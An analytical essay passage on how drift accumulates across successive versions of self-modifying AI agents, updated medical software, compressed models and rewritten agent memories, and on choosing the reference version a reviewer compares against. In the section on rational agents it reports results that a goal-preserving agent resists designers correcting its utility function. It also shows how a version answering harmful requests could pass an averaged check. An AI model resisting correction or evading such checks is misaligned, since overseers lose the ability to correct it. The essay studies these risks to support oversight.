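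The reviewer has no security parameter to raise. If she sees one randomly chosen harmful request and the agent's response, and her advantage in telling each version from the next is 0.01, then her advantage in telling v0 from v20 is at most 0.20. Conversely, if v0 and v20 differ by 0.20, at least one step must have changed the agent by 0.01 or more.

Advantage also grows with the number of answers. With about 8,150 prompts per version, the reviewer's significance test has an 80% chance of detecting a one-point drop and a 5% chance of a false alarm, so her advantage is 0.75. This helps explain how L can exceed 1, even though Barak notes that applying the same function to two distributions never increases the statistical distance between them. That rule would cover an update that used only one answer, but an update can train on thousands of answers, and two sets of that size can be much easier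 to tell apart than two single answers.

### Perfectly rational agents

The bounds so far treat the steps as given, but a self-modifying agent may choose them. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because its present goals are more likely to be achieved if its future versions share them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem and showed where it fails.

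In this model, an agent acts, observes the result and acts again. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action from the complete history so far. Each action consists of something the agent does in the world and the policy it will use next, so the agent can replace itself at every step. A *utility function* gives each step a value between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the expected discounted total, which can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ.

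Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future by the utility function it will have then. It does best by adopting a function that always returns 1. In their example, a chess program finds a bug that allows it to do this, and it no longer has any reason to win.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will make all future choices. It is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident.
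- A *realistic* agent uses its current utility function and correctly predicts what its successors will do.

They prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts acts equally well by the first utility function. Suppose the current policy acts optimally but would hand control to a successor that acts suboptimally after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation a positive probability, this handover has a lower expected value than returning control to the first policy, so an optimal policy wouldn't choose it. The successor must therefore act optimally too, and the same argument applies to each later policy.

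Each step thus loses no value, so the total loss is zero after any number of steps. Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues' result is stronger because it covers every optimal policy. But the policies match only in value, so behaviour can still change. Later versions may switch freely between actions that are equally good by the first utility function. They may also act badly in situations that the agent never reaches.

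The theorem assumes that the agent's utility and beliefs don't depend on its modifications, except through what it does in the world, and that the agent knows what each modification will do. It also doesn't cover ordinary learning, which Everitt and colleagues don't count as self-modification because a policy takes the whole history as input. An agent that consolidated its memories every night according to a fixed rule could go from v0 to v20 without changing its policy in their sense.

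Preserving a goal is also harmful if the goal is wrong. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its utility function. It may also modify itself to stop exploring if exploring lowers its expected utility.

### Agents that choose almost optimally

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept this model but dropped the assumption of perfect choice. Their *ε-optimizer* is an agent whose expected discounted utility is within ε of the best possible. They prove that by step t, the expected utility that the agent loses from then on, compared with going back to its first policy, is at most

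the smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ)

In the proof, a loss at step t is multiplied by γᵗ⁻¹ to discount it to the start. The total discounted loss is at most ε, so the loss at step t can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. The second term is the most that any agent can lose.

| Step t, with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 | Largest expected loss | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.074 | 0.7% |
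| 40 | 0.61 | 6% |
| 60 | 5.0 | 50% |
| 67 | 10 | 100% |

With heavier discounting, the bound reaches its ceiling in fewer steps. If the initial loss is again 0.1% of the maximum, the bound reaches its ceiling at step 11 for γ = 0.5 and at step 689 for γ = 0.99.

Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent that comes close to the bound. With the numbers in the table, it acts perfectly for 66 steps and then always takes the worst action. Seen from the start, everything after step 66 is worth less than 0.01, so the agent still counts as a 0.01-optimizer. Its behaviour deteriorates abruptly, even though the bound grows smoothly. A reviewer who compared neighbouring versions would see 65 perfect matches and then an obvious break.

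The limit applies to the average over possible histories, so the loss in a particular history can be much larger. With the same numbers, an agent could choose a successor that acts badly forever after an observation with a probability of one in a thousand. The loss would be 9 in that case but only 0.009 on average. (In the example as printed, the agent acts badly after the common observation, which would cost far too much. The argument works if the two are swapped.)

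Setting ε to zero recovers Everitt and colleagues' theorem, except that Tětek and colleagues claim only that it holds "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. They say a stronger claim would have counterexamples. But both papers assume that every observation has a positive probability. Every finite history then has a positive probability too, so a result that holds almost surely holds for all of them.

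In Tětek and colleagues' result, the loss grows only because future utility is discounted. With a fixed end date and no discounting, a loss at any step would count in full from the start, so the expected loss could never exceed ε. They acknowledge that someone who cares only about discounted utility has no reason to worry. The result is a problem for designers who care about the long run but use a discount because planning far ahead is too hard to compute.

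The contrast with agents that can't modify themselves also depends on holding those agents to a stricter standard. Tětek and colleagues conclude that such agents don't deteriorate, but this is true only if the agent has to be within ε of the best at every point in its history. Otherwise, a single fixed policy could act perfectly for 66 steps and badly afterwards, and it too would be a 0.01-optimizer at the start. If every version of the self-modifying agent had to meet the stricter standard under the original utility function, its loss would never exceed ε either.

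Finally, the model has no human operators who can correct the agent. Tětek and colleagues describe their figures as worst cases and don't claim that every such agent will do so badly. A reviewer who kept testing the agent and could restore an earlier version might be able to end the collapse soon after step 67.

### Why errors of knowledge do not compound

Tětek and colleagues get a different result for agents that choose perfectly but start with mistaken knowledge. If an agent's utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 out of a possible 10 when ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. If its predicted probabilities are wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, the limit is about 1.65 with the same γ, and neither limit grows with time.

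This happens because the agent is perfectly rational by its own mistaken standards. By Everitt and colleagues' theorem, it never adopts a successor that is worse by those standards, so the original mistake stays and no later step adds a new one. In the recursive bound, there is an error at the start, but e is zero after that.

An error that doesn't grow can still be very large. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9. It can receive either one unit of utility per step for seven steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for seven steps and one unit per step forever after. Using its own discount factor, it values these options at 5.2 and 4.8, so it takes the first, although they are worth 6.8 and 93.2 under the correct one.

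The assumption that knowledge stays fixed is also doubtful for real agents, which keep learning and condensing what they know. If each of twenty memory consolidations shifted the agent's utility function by up to 0.01, the total error could reach 0.20, and the limit on the loss would rise to 4 out of 10. A perfect optimizer would refuse such changes if it foresaw them, but a real agent may not notice them. Real agents also rarely choose perfectly. When an agent has several kinds of error, Tětek and colleagues add the separate limits, so any error of choice brings back the term that grows with time.

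### Adding up tested improvements

Some later theory is about whether an agent can still learn at all after modifying itself, as in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025). Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, return to the sum of the steps, but require a test before each one. Their agent keeps its language model fixed and rewrites its *harness*, the prompts, code and tools around the model. It adopts a change only if tests show enough improvement on tasks it used to fail and little change on tasks it used to complete. The improvement must outweigh the largest loss that the tests allow for, including measurement error.

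Each adopted change then has a guaranteed minimum gain in average reward, and these minimums add up to a guaranteed total. The risks of error also add up, so if each of twenty tests has at most a 0.25% chance of approving a change that falls short of its guarantee, the total holds with a probability of at least 95%. The steps needn't be independent, so this is true even though each version generates the next. If the users' tasks change over time, the guaranteed total shrinks by an amount that adds up over the steps.

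Cai and colleagues also limit how far performance on individual tasks can move from where it began, counting gains and losses alike. This limit is much less useful because the rule sets no maximum on change in the failed tasks, where the designers want improvement. Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks and has an average reward of 0.7. Each change must raise average reward by at least 0.03 through the failed tasks, and may alter performance on the others by at most 0.02 on average. If the failure rate stays near 30%, the limit exceeds 1, the largest change possible, at the third adoption, even with perfect measurement.

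An average can also hide a serious loss. In the same example, suppose harmful requests make up 1% of all tasks and the agent refuses every one. A new version that answered them all would change performance on the previously successful tasks by only about 0.014 on average, which is within the allowed 0.02. It would pass if it improved enough on the failed tasks. A reviewer worried about refusals would need a separate limit for them.

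## Choosing the version to compare with

Adding up step sizes gives only an upper limit on the distance between v0 and v20. A reviewer who has kept v0 can measure that distance directly and reject any version that has moved too far. Which versions she rejects depends on the reference she compares them with.

### Four references for one chain

Suppose the reviewer can measure refusal rates exactly and approves a version if its rate is at most 3 percentage points below the reference. The reference could be the previous version or v0, or she could require a pass against both. She could also ignore earlier versions and use a written specification, such as "refuses at least 90% of harmful requests".

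| Reference | Versions in the example chain that pass | Largest total fall allowed over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | v1 to v20 | 60 points |
| v0 | v1 to v3 | 3 points |
| Both | v1 to v3 | 3 points |
| Written floor of 90% | v1 to v5 | 5 points |

Every version passes the predecessor test, while the test against v0 fails from v4 on.

Requiring both tests makes no difference here, but it does if the agent improves first. Suppose the refusal rate rises to 99% and then drops to 93% in one step. The new version is 2 points below v0, so it passes that test, but it is 6 points below its predecessor, so it fails the other. A slow decline from 99% to 92%, at one point per step, passes both tests even though the agent loses more than it had gained.

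Arpit Bhayani, an engineer who builds agents at Razorpay, recommends comparing every edit with the original specification, because "comparing to the last state only hides compounding drift". He would also let an agent edit its examples and phrasing but never its goal or constraints, and would keep every version so developers can return to an earlier one. He offers this as practical advice, without data.

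### When v0 is the wrong standard

A test against v0 can block changes that people want. If it fails any large change in score, up or down, the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% on its coding benchmark would count as a failure. A one-sided test, which penalises only falls, avoids this when everyone agrees which direction is better. It doesn't help with the tone or length of answers, where neither direction is better in general.

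v0 may also be faulty. Suppose it refuses 30% of harmless medical questions, and a later version cuts this to 5% but also refuses 4 points fewer harmful requests. The reviewer may think that a good exchange, but the test against v0 rejects it. Meanwhile, a version that exactly matches v0 passes, although it answers 50 harmful requests in every thousand.

She could review a later version thoroughly and make it the new reference. Each change allows a further fall of up to 3 points, so four changes raise the limit from 3 points to 15. If she changes the reference at every step, she is back to comparing each version with its predecessor.

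A written specification can set a higher standard than v0 met. But it covers only what its writers thought to include, and a minimum of 90% allows the agent to drop from 95% to 90% in a single update.

### Bio-creep in medical software

Medical regulators face the same choice when a manufacturer keeps updating a diagnostic program. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to approve only "locked" algorithms, which don't change after approval. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers deploy changes without further review if they followed a protocol agreed with the FDA in advance. It didn't specify which tests the protocol should contain, and Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) tried to specify them in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*.

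Feng and colleagues were worried about "bio-creep", a problem from drug trials. A non-inferiority trial allows a new drug to be slightly worse than the one it is compared with, so if each trial uses the latest successful drug for comparison, the drugs can get steadily worse even though each one passed. The researchers think the risk is greater for software, which is quick and easy to change. Manufacturers may also have commercial reasons to make changes that don't help patients, since a product that keeps changing is harder for rivals to compare with their own. The study therefore lets the manufacturer propose any modification, including harmful ones.

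Its basic tool is the *acceptability graph*, in which an arrow from model f to model f′ means that f may be replaced by f′. The arrow exists if f′ meets two conditions:

- On every measure, f′ is worse than f by no more than a margin ε.
- On at least one measure, f′ is better than f.

The simulations measure sensitivity (the share of sick patients that the program identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients that it clears). The margin is 5 points for both.

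Acceptability isn't transitive. Suppose the first update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the second lowers specificity by 2.5 points and raises sensitivity by 1.25. Each update is acceptable relative to the model before it. But after both, sensitivity and specificity are each 1.25 points lower than at the start, so the resulting model is not acceptable relative to the original. A margin of zero would make acceptability transitive, but then no update could make anything worse.

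### Why testing against the original is not enough

Feng and colleagues first consider two simple policies. *Reset* compares each update with the most recently approved model, while *Baseline* compares it with the original model. Both approve an update only if a test at the 5% significance level shows that it is acceptable relative to that model.

Neither policy limits errors over time. A manufacturer who submits a hundred bad updates gets a hundred chances for one to pass by luck. Under Baseline, a program that has improved a lot can also get much worse in one update and still be acceptable relative to the first model. Feng and colleagues therefore count an approval as bad if the new model is unacceptable relative to *any* model approved earlier.

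Their first error rate, the Bad Approval Count (BAC), is the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. To control it, they test each proposal against every approved model, from the oldest to the newest, and stop at the first failure. Each test can use the full significance level assigned to the proposal. A bad proposal can be approved only if it wrongly passes the test against the first model relative to which it is unacceptable, so the later tests add no risk.

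Each proposal then uses part of a fixed error budget, and that part becomes available again when the proposal leaves the window. In the simulations, the budget is 0.2 and the window is 15 time points. Spreading the budget evenly gives each proposal a significance level of about 0.013, much stricter than Reset's 0.05. With an infinite window, the budget would eventually run out and all approvals would stop. A finite window avoids this but lets errors accumulate slowly, and over 200 time points the guarantee permits two or three bad approvals on average.

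The second pair of error rates, the Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios (BABR), allows more errors when the program is really improving. A *benchmark* is an approved model that has proved better than the previous benchmark, with no margin for being worse. Feng and colleagues divide the number of bad approvals, and separately the number of bad benchmarks, by one plus the number of new benchmarks in the window, so each new benchmark increases the number of errors allowed. They didn't divide by the number of approvals because a manufacturer could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two models that are acceptable relative to each other.

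If a policy makes no bad approvals, no measure falls more than one margin below the highest level that any approved model reached. For the agent that rose to 99%, a 3-point margin would stop the decline at 96%. This is much stricter than testing against v0 and the predecessor, which allowed a slow fall to 92%. However, it also preserves any fault that once raised a score. If an approved version reached 99% by also refusing harmless questions, and no other measure penalised this, every later version would have to stay near 99%.

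### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues ran five simulations, with 50 repetitions each. In the first, which lasted 200 time points, every proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures swapped roles each time. In the second, which lasted 100, the proposed models improved for the first 15 time points and then switched between worsening and improving every 10.

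| Policy | Steady decline: bad approvals | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad approvals | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Reset | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% |
| Baseline | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.30 | 74.9% |
| BAC | 0 | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% |
| BABR | 0 | 77.7% | 0 | 79.9% |

The figures for bad approvals are averages for the worst window, and specificity stayed within about half a point of sensitivity. Under Reset, the declining program lost 7.3 points of sensitivity, more than the 5-point margin that each update had to meet. Baseline prevented most of that loss. In the second simulation, however, Baseline approved about 42 updates, including many that were worse than the model in use, because almost anything still beat the original once the models had improved. Reset approved fewer than three and ended with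 the best model.

Neither the predecessor nor the original is always the safer reference, because the predecessor is a poor choice when each version is slightly worse than the last, and the original is a poor one when the program improves and then declines. BAC and BABR did well in both cases.

The next two simulations measured the cost of this protection when updates are good. In one, the manufacturer retrained a model on a growing set of patients for 40 time points. All the policies that allowed updates ended with sensitivity above 95%, but BAC and BABR took longer to get there. Average sensitivity over the whole period was 82.5% for both, compared with 84.0% for Reset and 92.2% for approving everything. In the other, each proposal improved both measures by 4 points relative to the latest approved model. Average sensitivity was 75.3% for BAC, 75.7% for BABR and 77.1% for Reset. (The text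 of the study gives a gap of 4 points between the final models under BABR and Reset, but its table of results gives both as 80.2%.)

In the fifth simulation, performance rose and fell over time. The BAC policy still worked when proposals stayed worse than the current model. It failed when bad proposals looked better at certain moments, leaving a final model with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original.

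These results come from artificial data with two measures and a deliberately simple manufacturer, so the exact percentages won't carry over to a language-model agent. The contrast between Reset and Baseline should carry over, because it follows from the choice of reference. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up many good updates. They suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

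### When the world changes around the original

The BAC and BABR guarantees assume that the patient population stays the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) drops this assumption and allows the population to change by a limited amount at each time point. The program can also abstain from a prediction for a fixed penalty. For an agent, abstaining could mean passing a request to a person.

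The method starts with several approval strategies, from always abstaining to approving every update at once, and gives them equal weight. After each batch of results, it multiplies every strategy's weight by

exp(−λ × the strategy's average loss)

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The constant λ sets how quickly the method learns. Strategies that led to poor predictions lose influence, and if all the models do badly, the weight shifts towards abstaining.

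With suitable settings, the average loss over the whole period can't exceed the loss assigned to abstaining plus a margin. The reference is therefore a fixed standard, like a written specification, rather than an earlier version. The guarantee can be loose, however. In the simulations, Feng set the loss for abstaining equal to the first model's loss and the margin at 60% of that, so a program could have an average loss 60% higher than the original's and still meet the guarantee. The method also needs a correct label for every case, which is hard to get for many of an agent's tasks.

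It did better in simulations than its guarantee. Feng tested it in four settings, two with changing populations and two with stable ones. A version that chose among twelve strategies matched or beat the best of four fixed strategies in every setting, even though the ranking of the fixed strategies varied widely between settings.

She also used two real datasets. In the first, models predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using records from more than 40,000 patients over about ten years. The loss of a model that never changed rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every retrained model gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, compared with about 0.08 for the learning method. In the second, a model trained on Yelp reviews from January 2008 predicted the star ratings of later reviews. Its average error rose from 0.85 stars to 1.15 by 2018.

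In both cases the original performed worse over time even though it hadn't changed. A reviewer who compares v20 with v0's score from a year ago may therefore blame the agent for a change in users' requests. She can separate the effects of changes in the agent from those of changes in the requests by running the stored v0 again on today's requests. But v0 may be a poor standard for today's work, so she should also check both versions against a specification.

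The FDA's 2019 proposal has meanwhile become guidance on "predetermined change control plans", currently *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a manufacturer with such a plan can update its software without a new application for each covered change. Some modifications still require a new application. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), which summarises the previous edition, a plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely impact. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance isn't legally enforceable.

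A plan of this kind specifies in writing which changes are permitted. It would protect against bio-creep only if its validation tests compared updates with more than just the latest version.

### Continuity and identifiability

Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, define both kinds of comparison for agents built on language models. They begin with a list of identity "ingredients", such as the agent's name, its role and a privacy rule. Each ingredient becomes a condition that software can check, for example whether certain words are in the prompt that the model is currently processing. An ingredient is *active* when its condition holds. With k ingredients on the list, the distance between two states is

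d(s, s′) = (number of ingredients active in only one of the two states) / k

*Continuity* compares a state with the one just before it:

C = 1 − d(current state, previous state)

*Identifiability* compares the agent's current state with a fixed reference state. It is 1 if the distance between the two states is at most a threshold δ, and 0 otherwise.

An agent can score high on continuity at every step and still stop being identifiable. Suppose an agent has 20 ingredients, all active in v0, and the threshold is a distance of 0.1 from v0. If it loses one ingredient at every step, its continuity is 0.95 each time. By v3 it has lost three of the 20, a distance of 0.15, so it is no longer identifiable, and by v20 it has lost them all.

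Average continuity doesn't even show what kind of change took place:

| What happens over 20 steps | Average continuity | Distance from v0 to v20 | Identifiable at v20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses one ingredient at every step | 0.95 | 1 | No |
| Loses all 20 at step 10, otherwise unchanged | 0.95 | 1 | No |
| Loses one ingredient, regains it, and repeats | 0.95 | 0 | Yes |

By the triangle inequality, an average similarity of 0.95 over 20 steps limits the distance between v0 and the last version to 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is the largest distance possible anyway. Only the comparison with v0 distinguishes the third agent from the other two.

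Perrier and Bennett add three further measures, including *recovery* and *consistency*. Recovery is the share of an agent's distance from the reference that a correction removes. If a correction reduces a drifted agent's distance from 0.4 to 0.1, recovery is about 0.75. When an agent is asked a question repeatedly, consistency is the share of pairs of its answers that are sufficiently alike.

*Persistence* has a weak and a strong form. The weak form requires every ingredient to be active at some point within a window of time, while the strong form requires all of them to be active at the same moment. Suppose a privacy rule is in the prompt at every even step and the agent's current goal at every odd step. Weak persistence is perfect, but strong persistence is zero because the agent never has both in its prompt when it chooses an action. A reviewer who asked about each ingredient separately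 could easily miss this.

The paper defines these measures but doesn't test them on real agents. The measures also depend entirely on the list, so if training lowers the refusal rate by 20 points and leaves the prompts untouched, continuity and identifiability can both stay at 1 from v0 to v20.

### What the 2025 framework measured

An earlier paper, *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025), uses some of the same names for different measures. There, continuity is how often the agent correctly answers questions about earlier parts of a conversation. Identifiability is the share of fresh copies of an agent whose self-descriptions are close to a reference description. Consistency measures whether the agent gives similar answers to rephrased questions.

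The persistence score in this paper compares each session's self-description with the next, so, like other tests that compare neighbouring versions, it can miss a large change made in small steps. It also divides each distance by the largest distance between any two sessions. If an agent changes evenly in one direction over 21 sessions, each step is a twentieth of the largest distance, and the score is 0.95 regardless of the size of the total change.

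The paper's definition of identity has a related problem. It counts two states as the same exactly when every attribute differs by no more than a threshold, and it assumes that this is an equivalence relation. But closeness within a threshold is generally only a tolerance relation, so the first state can match the second, and the second the third, when the first doesn't match the third. Another part of the definition avoids this problem by counting an attribute as part of the agent's identity only if its values at any two times differ by no more than the threshold.

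Perrier and Bennett tried the framework on agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. A language model wrote each agent's profile, and the agent then went through a series of interactions. In five experiments, they varied things like the agent's memory, tools and the strength of corrective prompts.

| Experiment's focus | Identifiability | Continuity | Consistency | Persistence | Recovery |
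|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall with and without tools | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rephrased questions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory across sessions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recovery after a disturbance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In three experiments the agent had perfect persistence but zero identifiability, so it resembled its previous self but not its reference description. An agent that never matched the description would get the same scores, so they don't necessarily show drift. Perrier and Bennett suggest that the matching rule may have been too strict. Scores of exactly 0 or 1, with no measure of variation, also provide little evidence about gradual change.

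The study separately measured how far the agent's self-description had moved from its starting point. In the first experiment, this distance stayed low, jumped at about turn 11 and then levelled off, so comparing neighbouring turns would also have caught the change. The agent's stated role and version had changed considerably by turn 6, while its main directive and catchphrase stayed fairly stable.

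Higher identity scores also didn't reliably mean better work. In the memory experiment, the agent scored perfectly on persistence with and without stored memories, but it planned better without them.

### Testing against an identity contract

In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) use a written specification as the reference. Their benchmark, PAI-Bench, gives an agent an "identity contract" that covers its name and core properties, its lineage, its mission, its values and their order of priority, its ways of working, and the rules for changing any of these. An authorised change creates a new version of the contract. This removes one objection to using v0, since the reference can change when people want the agent to change. But many small amendments can add up to a large change, so a reviewer should also compare the latest contract with the first.

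Zhao and Zhao wrote 16 fictional identities and installed each on three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol. They gave each agent 32 tests, each in a new conversation, and collected 1,536 responses. In these tests, they asked for single facts, posed decisions that depended on the agent's values, tried to plant false identities, and made authorised changes that they later reversed. The agents could not see the expected answers.

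The clearest result concerns the agent's "direct parent", the identity that the contract places just before it in its lineage. All 48 combinations of identity and model named the parent correctly when asked for it directly, but only one mentioned the parent when asked to describe itself in four sentences covering who it was, where it came from, what it was there to do and how it addressed its collaborator.

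In a follow-up with eight identities and one model, Zhao and Zhao kept the four-sentence format but asked explicitly for the agent's name, parent, mission and form of address. The number of answers that included the name, parent and form of address rose from none to seven. In another follow-up, they changed only the labels for the agent's software in its startup text, and the share of self-descriptions that included the agent's name rose from one in eight to seven in eight.

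A reviewer could therefore mistake a change in the wording of her questions for drift in the agent. If she asks v0 to name its parent but asks v20 to describe itself, she may conclude that the agent has forgotten its lineage when it can still state it. She needs to ask every version the same questions, and to test decisions as well as recall. Across models and sets of identities, average scores ranged from 71% to 80% on recall questions and from 56% to 83% on tests of whether the agent acted on its values and ways of working.

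For half of the responses, Zhao and Zhao also compared the grades of two AI judges, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The judges gave exactly the same grade only 48% of the time, and the average overall score was 12.5 points lower with Claude as the judge. A reviewer who switched from GPT-6 Astra to Claude between v0 and v20 could record a large decline in an agent that hadn't changed.

Zhao and Zhao haven't yet used the benchmark to follow one agent through successive changes. They compared separate installations, took one response per test in each, and had no human graders to check the judges. They propose running the same identities and tests before and after an agent moves to a different model. A reviewer could do the same at regular points along a chain, starting with several runs on v0 to measure how much the scores vary when nothing has changed.

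## Measuring accumulated change in compressed models and consolidated memories

Developers compress a model to save memory or money, and an agent consolidates its notes to save space. Neither step is meant to change the agent's behavior, so a reviewer may check only that the agent still does its job about as well as before, but a test of average performance can miss a lot of change in behavior.

### Compression can change answers without changing accuracy

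Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Pruning deletes weights that seem to matter little. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one.

In *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues pointed out that a compressed model can score almost the same as the original despite many changed answers, which they called "flips". Some right answers become wrong and about as many wrong ones become right, so the score hardly changes. Singh found that 14% disagreement was typical on MMLU. At that rate, a model that answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly could get 70 of those wrong after compression and 70 others right, and its accuracy would still be 70%.

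These figures come from comparing one compressed model with its original. Over a chain of compressions, flips may or may not add up. Suppose a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, and each compression turns 10 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right. Accuracy stays at 70%, and neighbouring versions differ on 2% of questions. If each step flips a fresh random selection of questions, the distance from v0 grows along the chain. It stays around 2% if the flips are confined to 40 borderline questions on which every version, including v0, is as likely to be right as wrong.

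| Steps from v0 | Accuracy | Questions that differ from the previous version | Differ from v0, random flips | Differ from v0, same 40 borderline questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 70% | 2% | 9% | 2% |
| 10 | 70% | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| 20 | 70% | 2% | 26% | 2% |

With random flips, the difference from v0 eventually approaches 42%, the difference expected between two unrelated models that each get 70% right. The reviewer can't tell the two cases apart from accuracy or from the number of flips at each step, but she can do so without running v0 again if she has stored its answer to every question. She should still run v0 twice at the start to see how many answers flip by chance.

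The order of steps can matter too. Rounding a weight again to the same precision changes nothing, so repeating a quantization needn't add any error. But rounding in stages, each coarser than the last, can leave a weight further from its original value than a single rounding would, even if each stage is rounded correctly. If halves round up, a weight of 0.449 becomes 0.45, then 0.5, then 1, while rounding it straight to a whole number gives 0.

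Successive distillation has a similar weakness. If each student learns only from the student before it, it copies that model's mistakes along with its skills, and training no longer corrects those mistakes against v0. A developer who has kept v0 can avoid both problems by making every compressed version directly from it. This doesn't work if the agent has learned something since v0 that the developer wants to keep.

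### What a summary leaves out

An agent built on a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When a long task fills the window, the software around the model usually performs *context compaction*, replacing the earlier history with a summary from which the agent continues. Memory consolidation similarly condenses the notes an agent keeps between sessions.

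In both cases, two different histories can produce the same summary, as with the two delivery customers whose records were reduced to the same note. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on agents with very long histories, writes this as C(H₁) = C(H₂) with H₁ ≠ H₂, where C is compaction. The model that writes the summary must select what to keep before anyone knows the next question.

Summaries tend to lose exact figures and exceptions first, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026). In its example, a summary may keep the fact that the cancer drug erlotinib works against several related enzymes but drop the figures for how strongly it acts on each. A test of average recall may barely detect such a loss. A summary that keeps 49 of 50 facts scores 98%, even if the missing fact is the account number for the next payment. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between tasks,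 Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that consolidation can delete the one identifier or date that a later action needs while the summary still scores well overall.

Tests of task success give mixed results. *CliffCompaction* (2026) describes a compaction method for coding agents that barely changes their success rate. An agent using the model Kimi K2.6 solved 73.87% of tasks with the full context and 73.27% when the software compacted its history at 32,000 tokens. On another set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, it solved slightly more with compaction (61.42%) than without (59.16%). These overall rates don't show whether the agent solved the same tasks each time.

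*CompAct-Bench* (2026) found much larger losses. All of its tasks come from runs that succeeded without compaction. After compaction, the best method completed 68.5% of them and the average method 56.7%. Part of this drop may come from how the tasks were selected, since an agent that solved a task once may fail on a second attempt even with its full history. But selection can't easily explain the errors in the case studies, where an agent with a compacted history treated an unfinished job as finished or went back to an option it had already ruled out. In such cases the summary may mention the job or option but misstate whether it was finished or ruled out.

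### From mild food to ghost peppers

A memory can also change meaning through a series of small rewrites. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example that is very close to a sorites. A user tells an agent that they like mild spicy food. The agent later condenses its notes and writes that the user likes spicy food, then condenses them again and writes that the user loves very spicy food. It ends up suggesting wings made with ghost peppers, which are among the world's hottest chillies.

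A reviewer could easily approve each rewrite. "Likes spicy food" is a fair summary of the first note if the reviewer isn't thinking about how hot the food should be. The error becomes obvious only when someone compares the last note with the user's own words.

Lam and colleagues propose to keep those words. Their design, the Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM) framework, has two stores. One is a working memory that the agent can rewrite. The other is a *ledger*, a log of raw observations to which the software can add entries but whose existing entries it can never alter. They define drift as

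δ = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

M is the current memory, and K is the truth it should reflect. In practice, the ledger substitutes for K. E is an *embedding* model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. The similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

One advantage of the ledger over v0's memory as a reference is that it grows. If the user later writes that they have come to enjoy hot curries, that is added to the ledger, and a note about liking hot food is then an update instead of drift. But the ledger now contains two conflicting statements, and someone has to decide which one counts. Lam and colleagues list this as an open problem. Their example is a user's change of address, which a strict check against old facts might reject.

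The framework has two defences against drift. The first checks each proposed note against a set of protected facts and rejects it if it contradicts them. This check would probably not prevent the drift to ghost peppers. Someone can like both mild spicy food and spicy food in general, so no rewrite strictly contradicts the original statement. The second defence, *reconciliation*, periodically corrects the working memory from the ledger and could restore the word "mild".

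Lam and colleagues also bound the accumulated error. Without reconciliation, the errors from every rewrite can add up. If each rewrite adds at most ε and the software reconciles the memory every N rewrites, the total error stays below about N × ε plus any error that reconciliation leaves. For a year of nightly rewrites with ε = 0.01, weekly reconciliation lowers the limit from 3.65 to 0.07 plus that remaining error.

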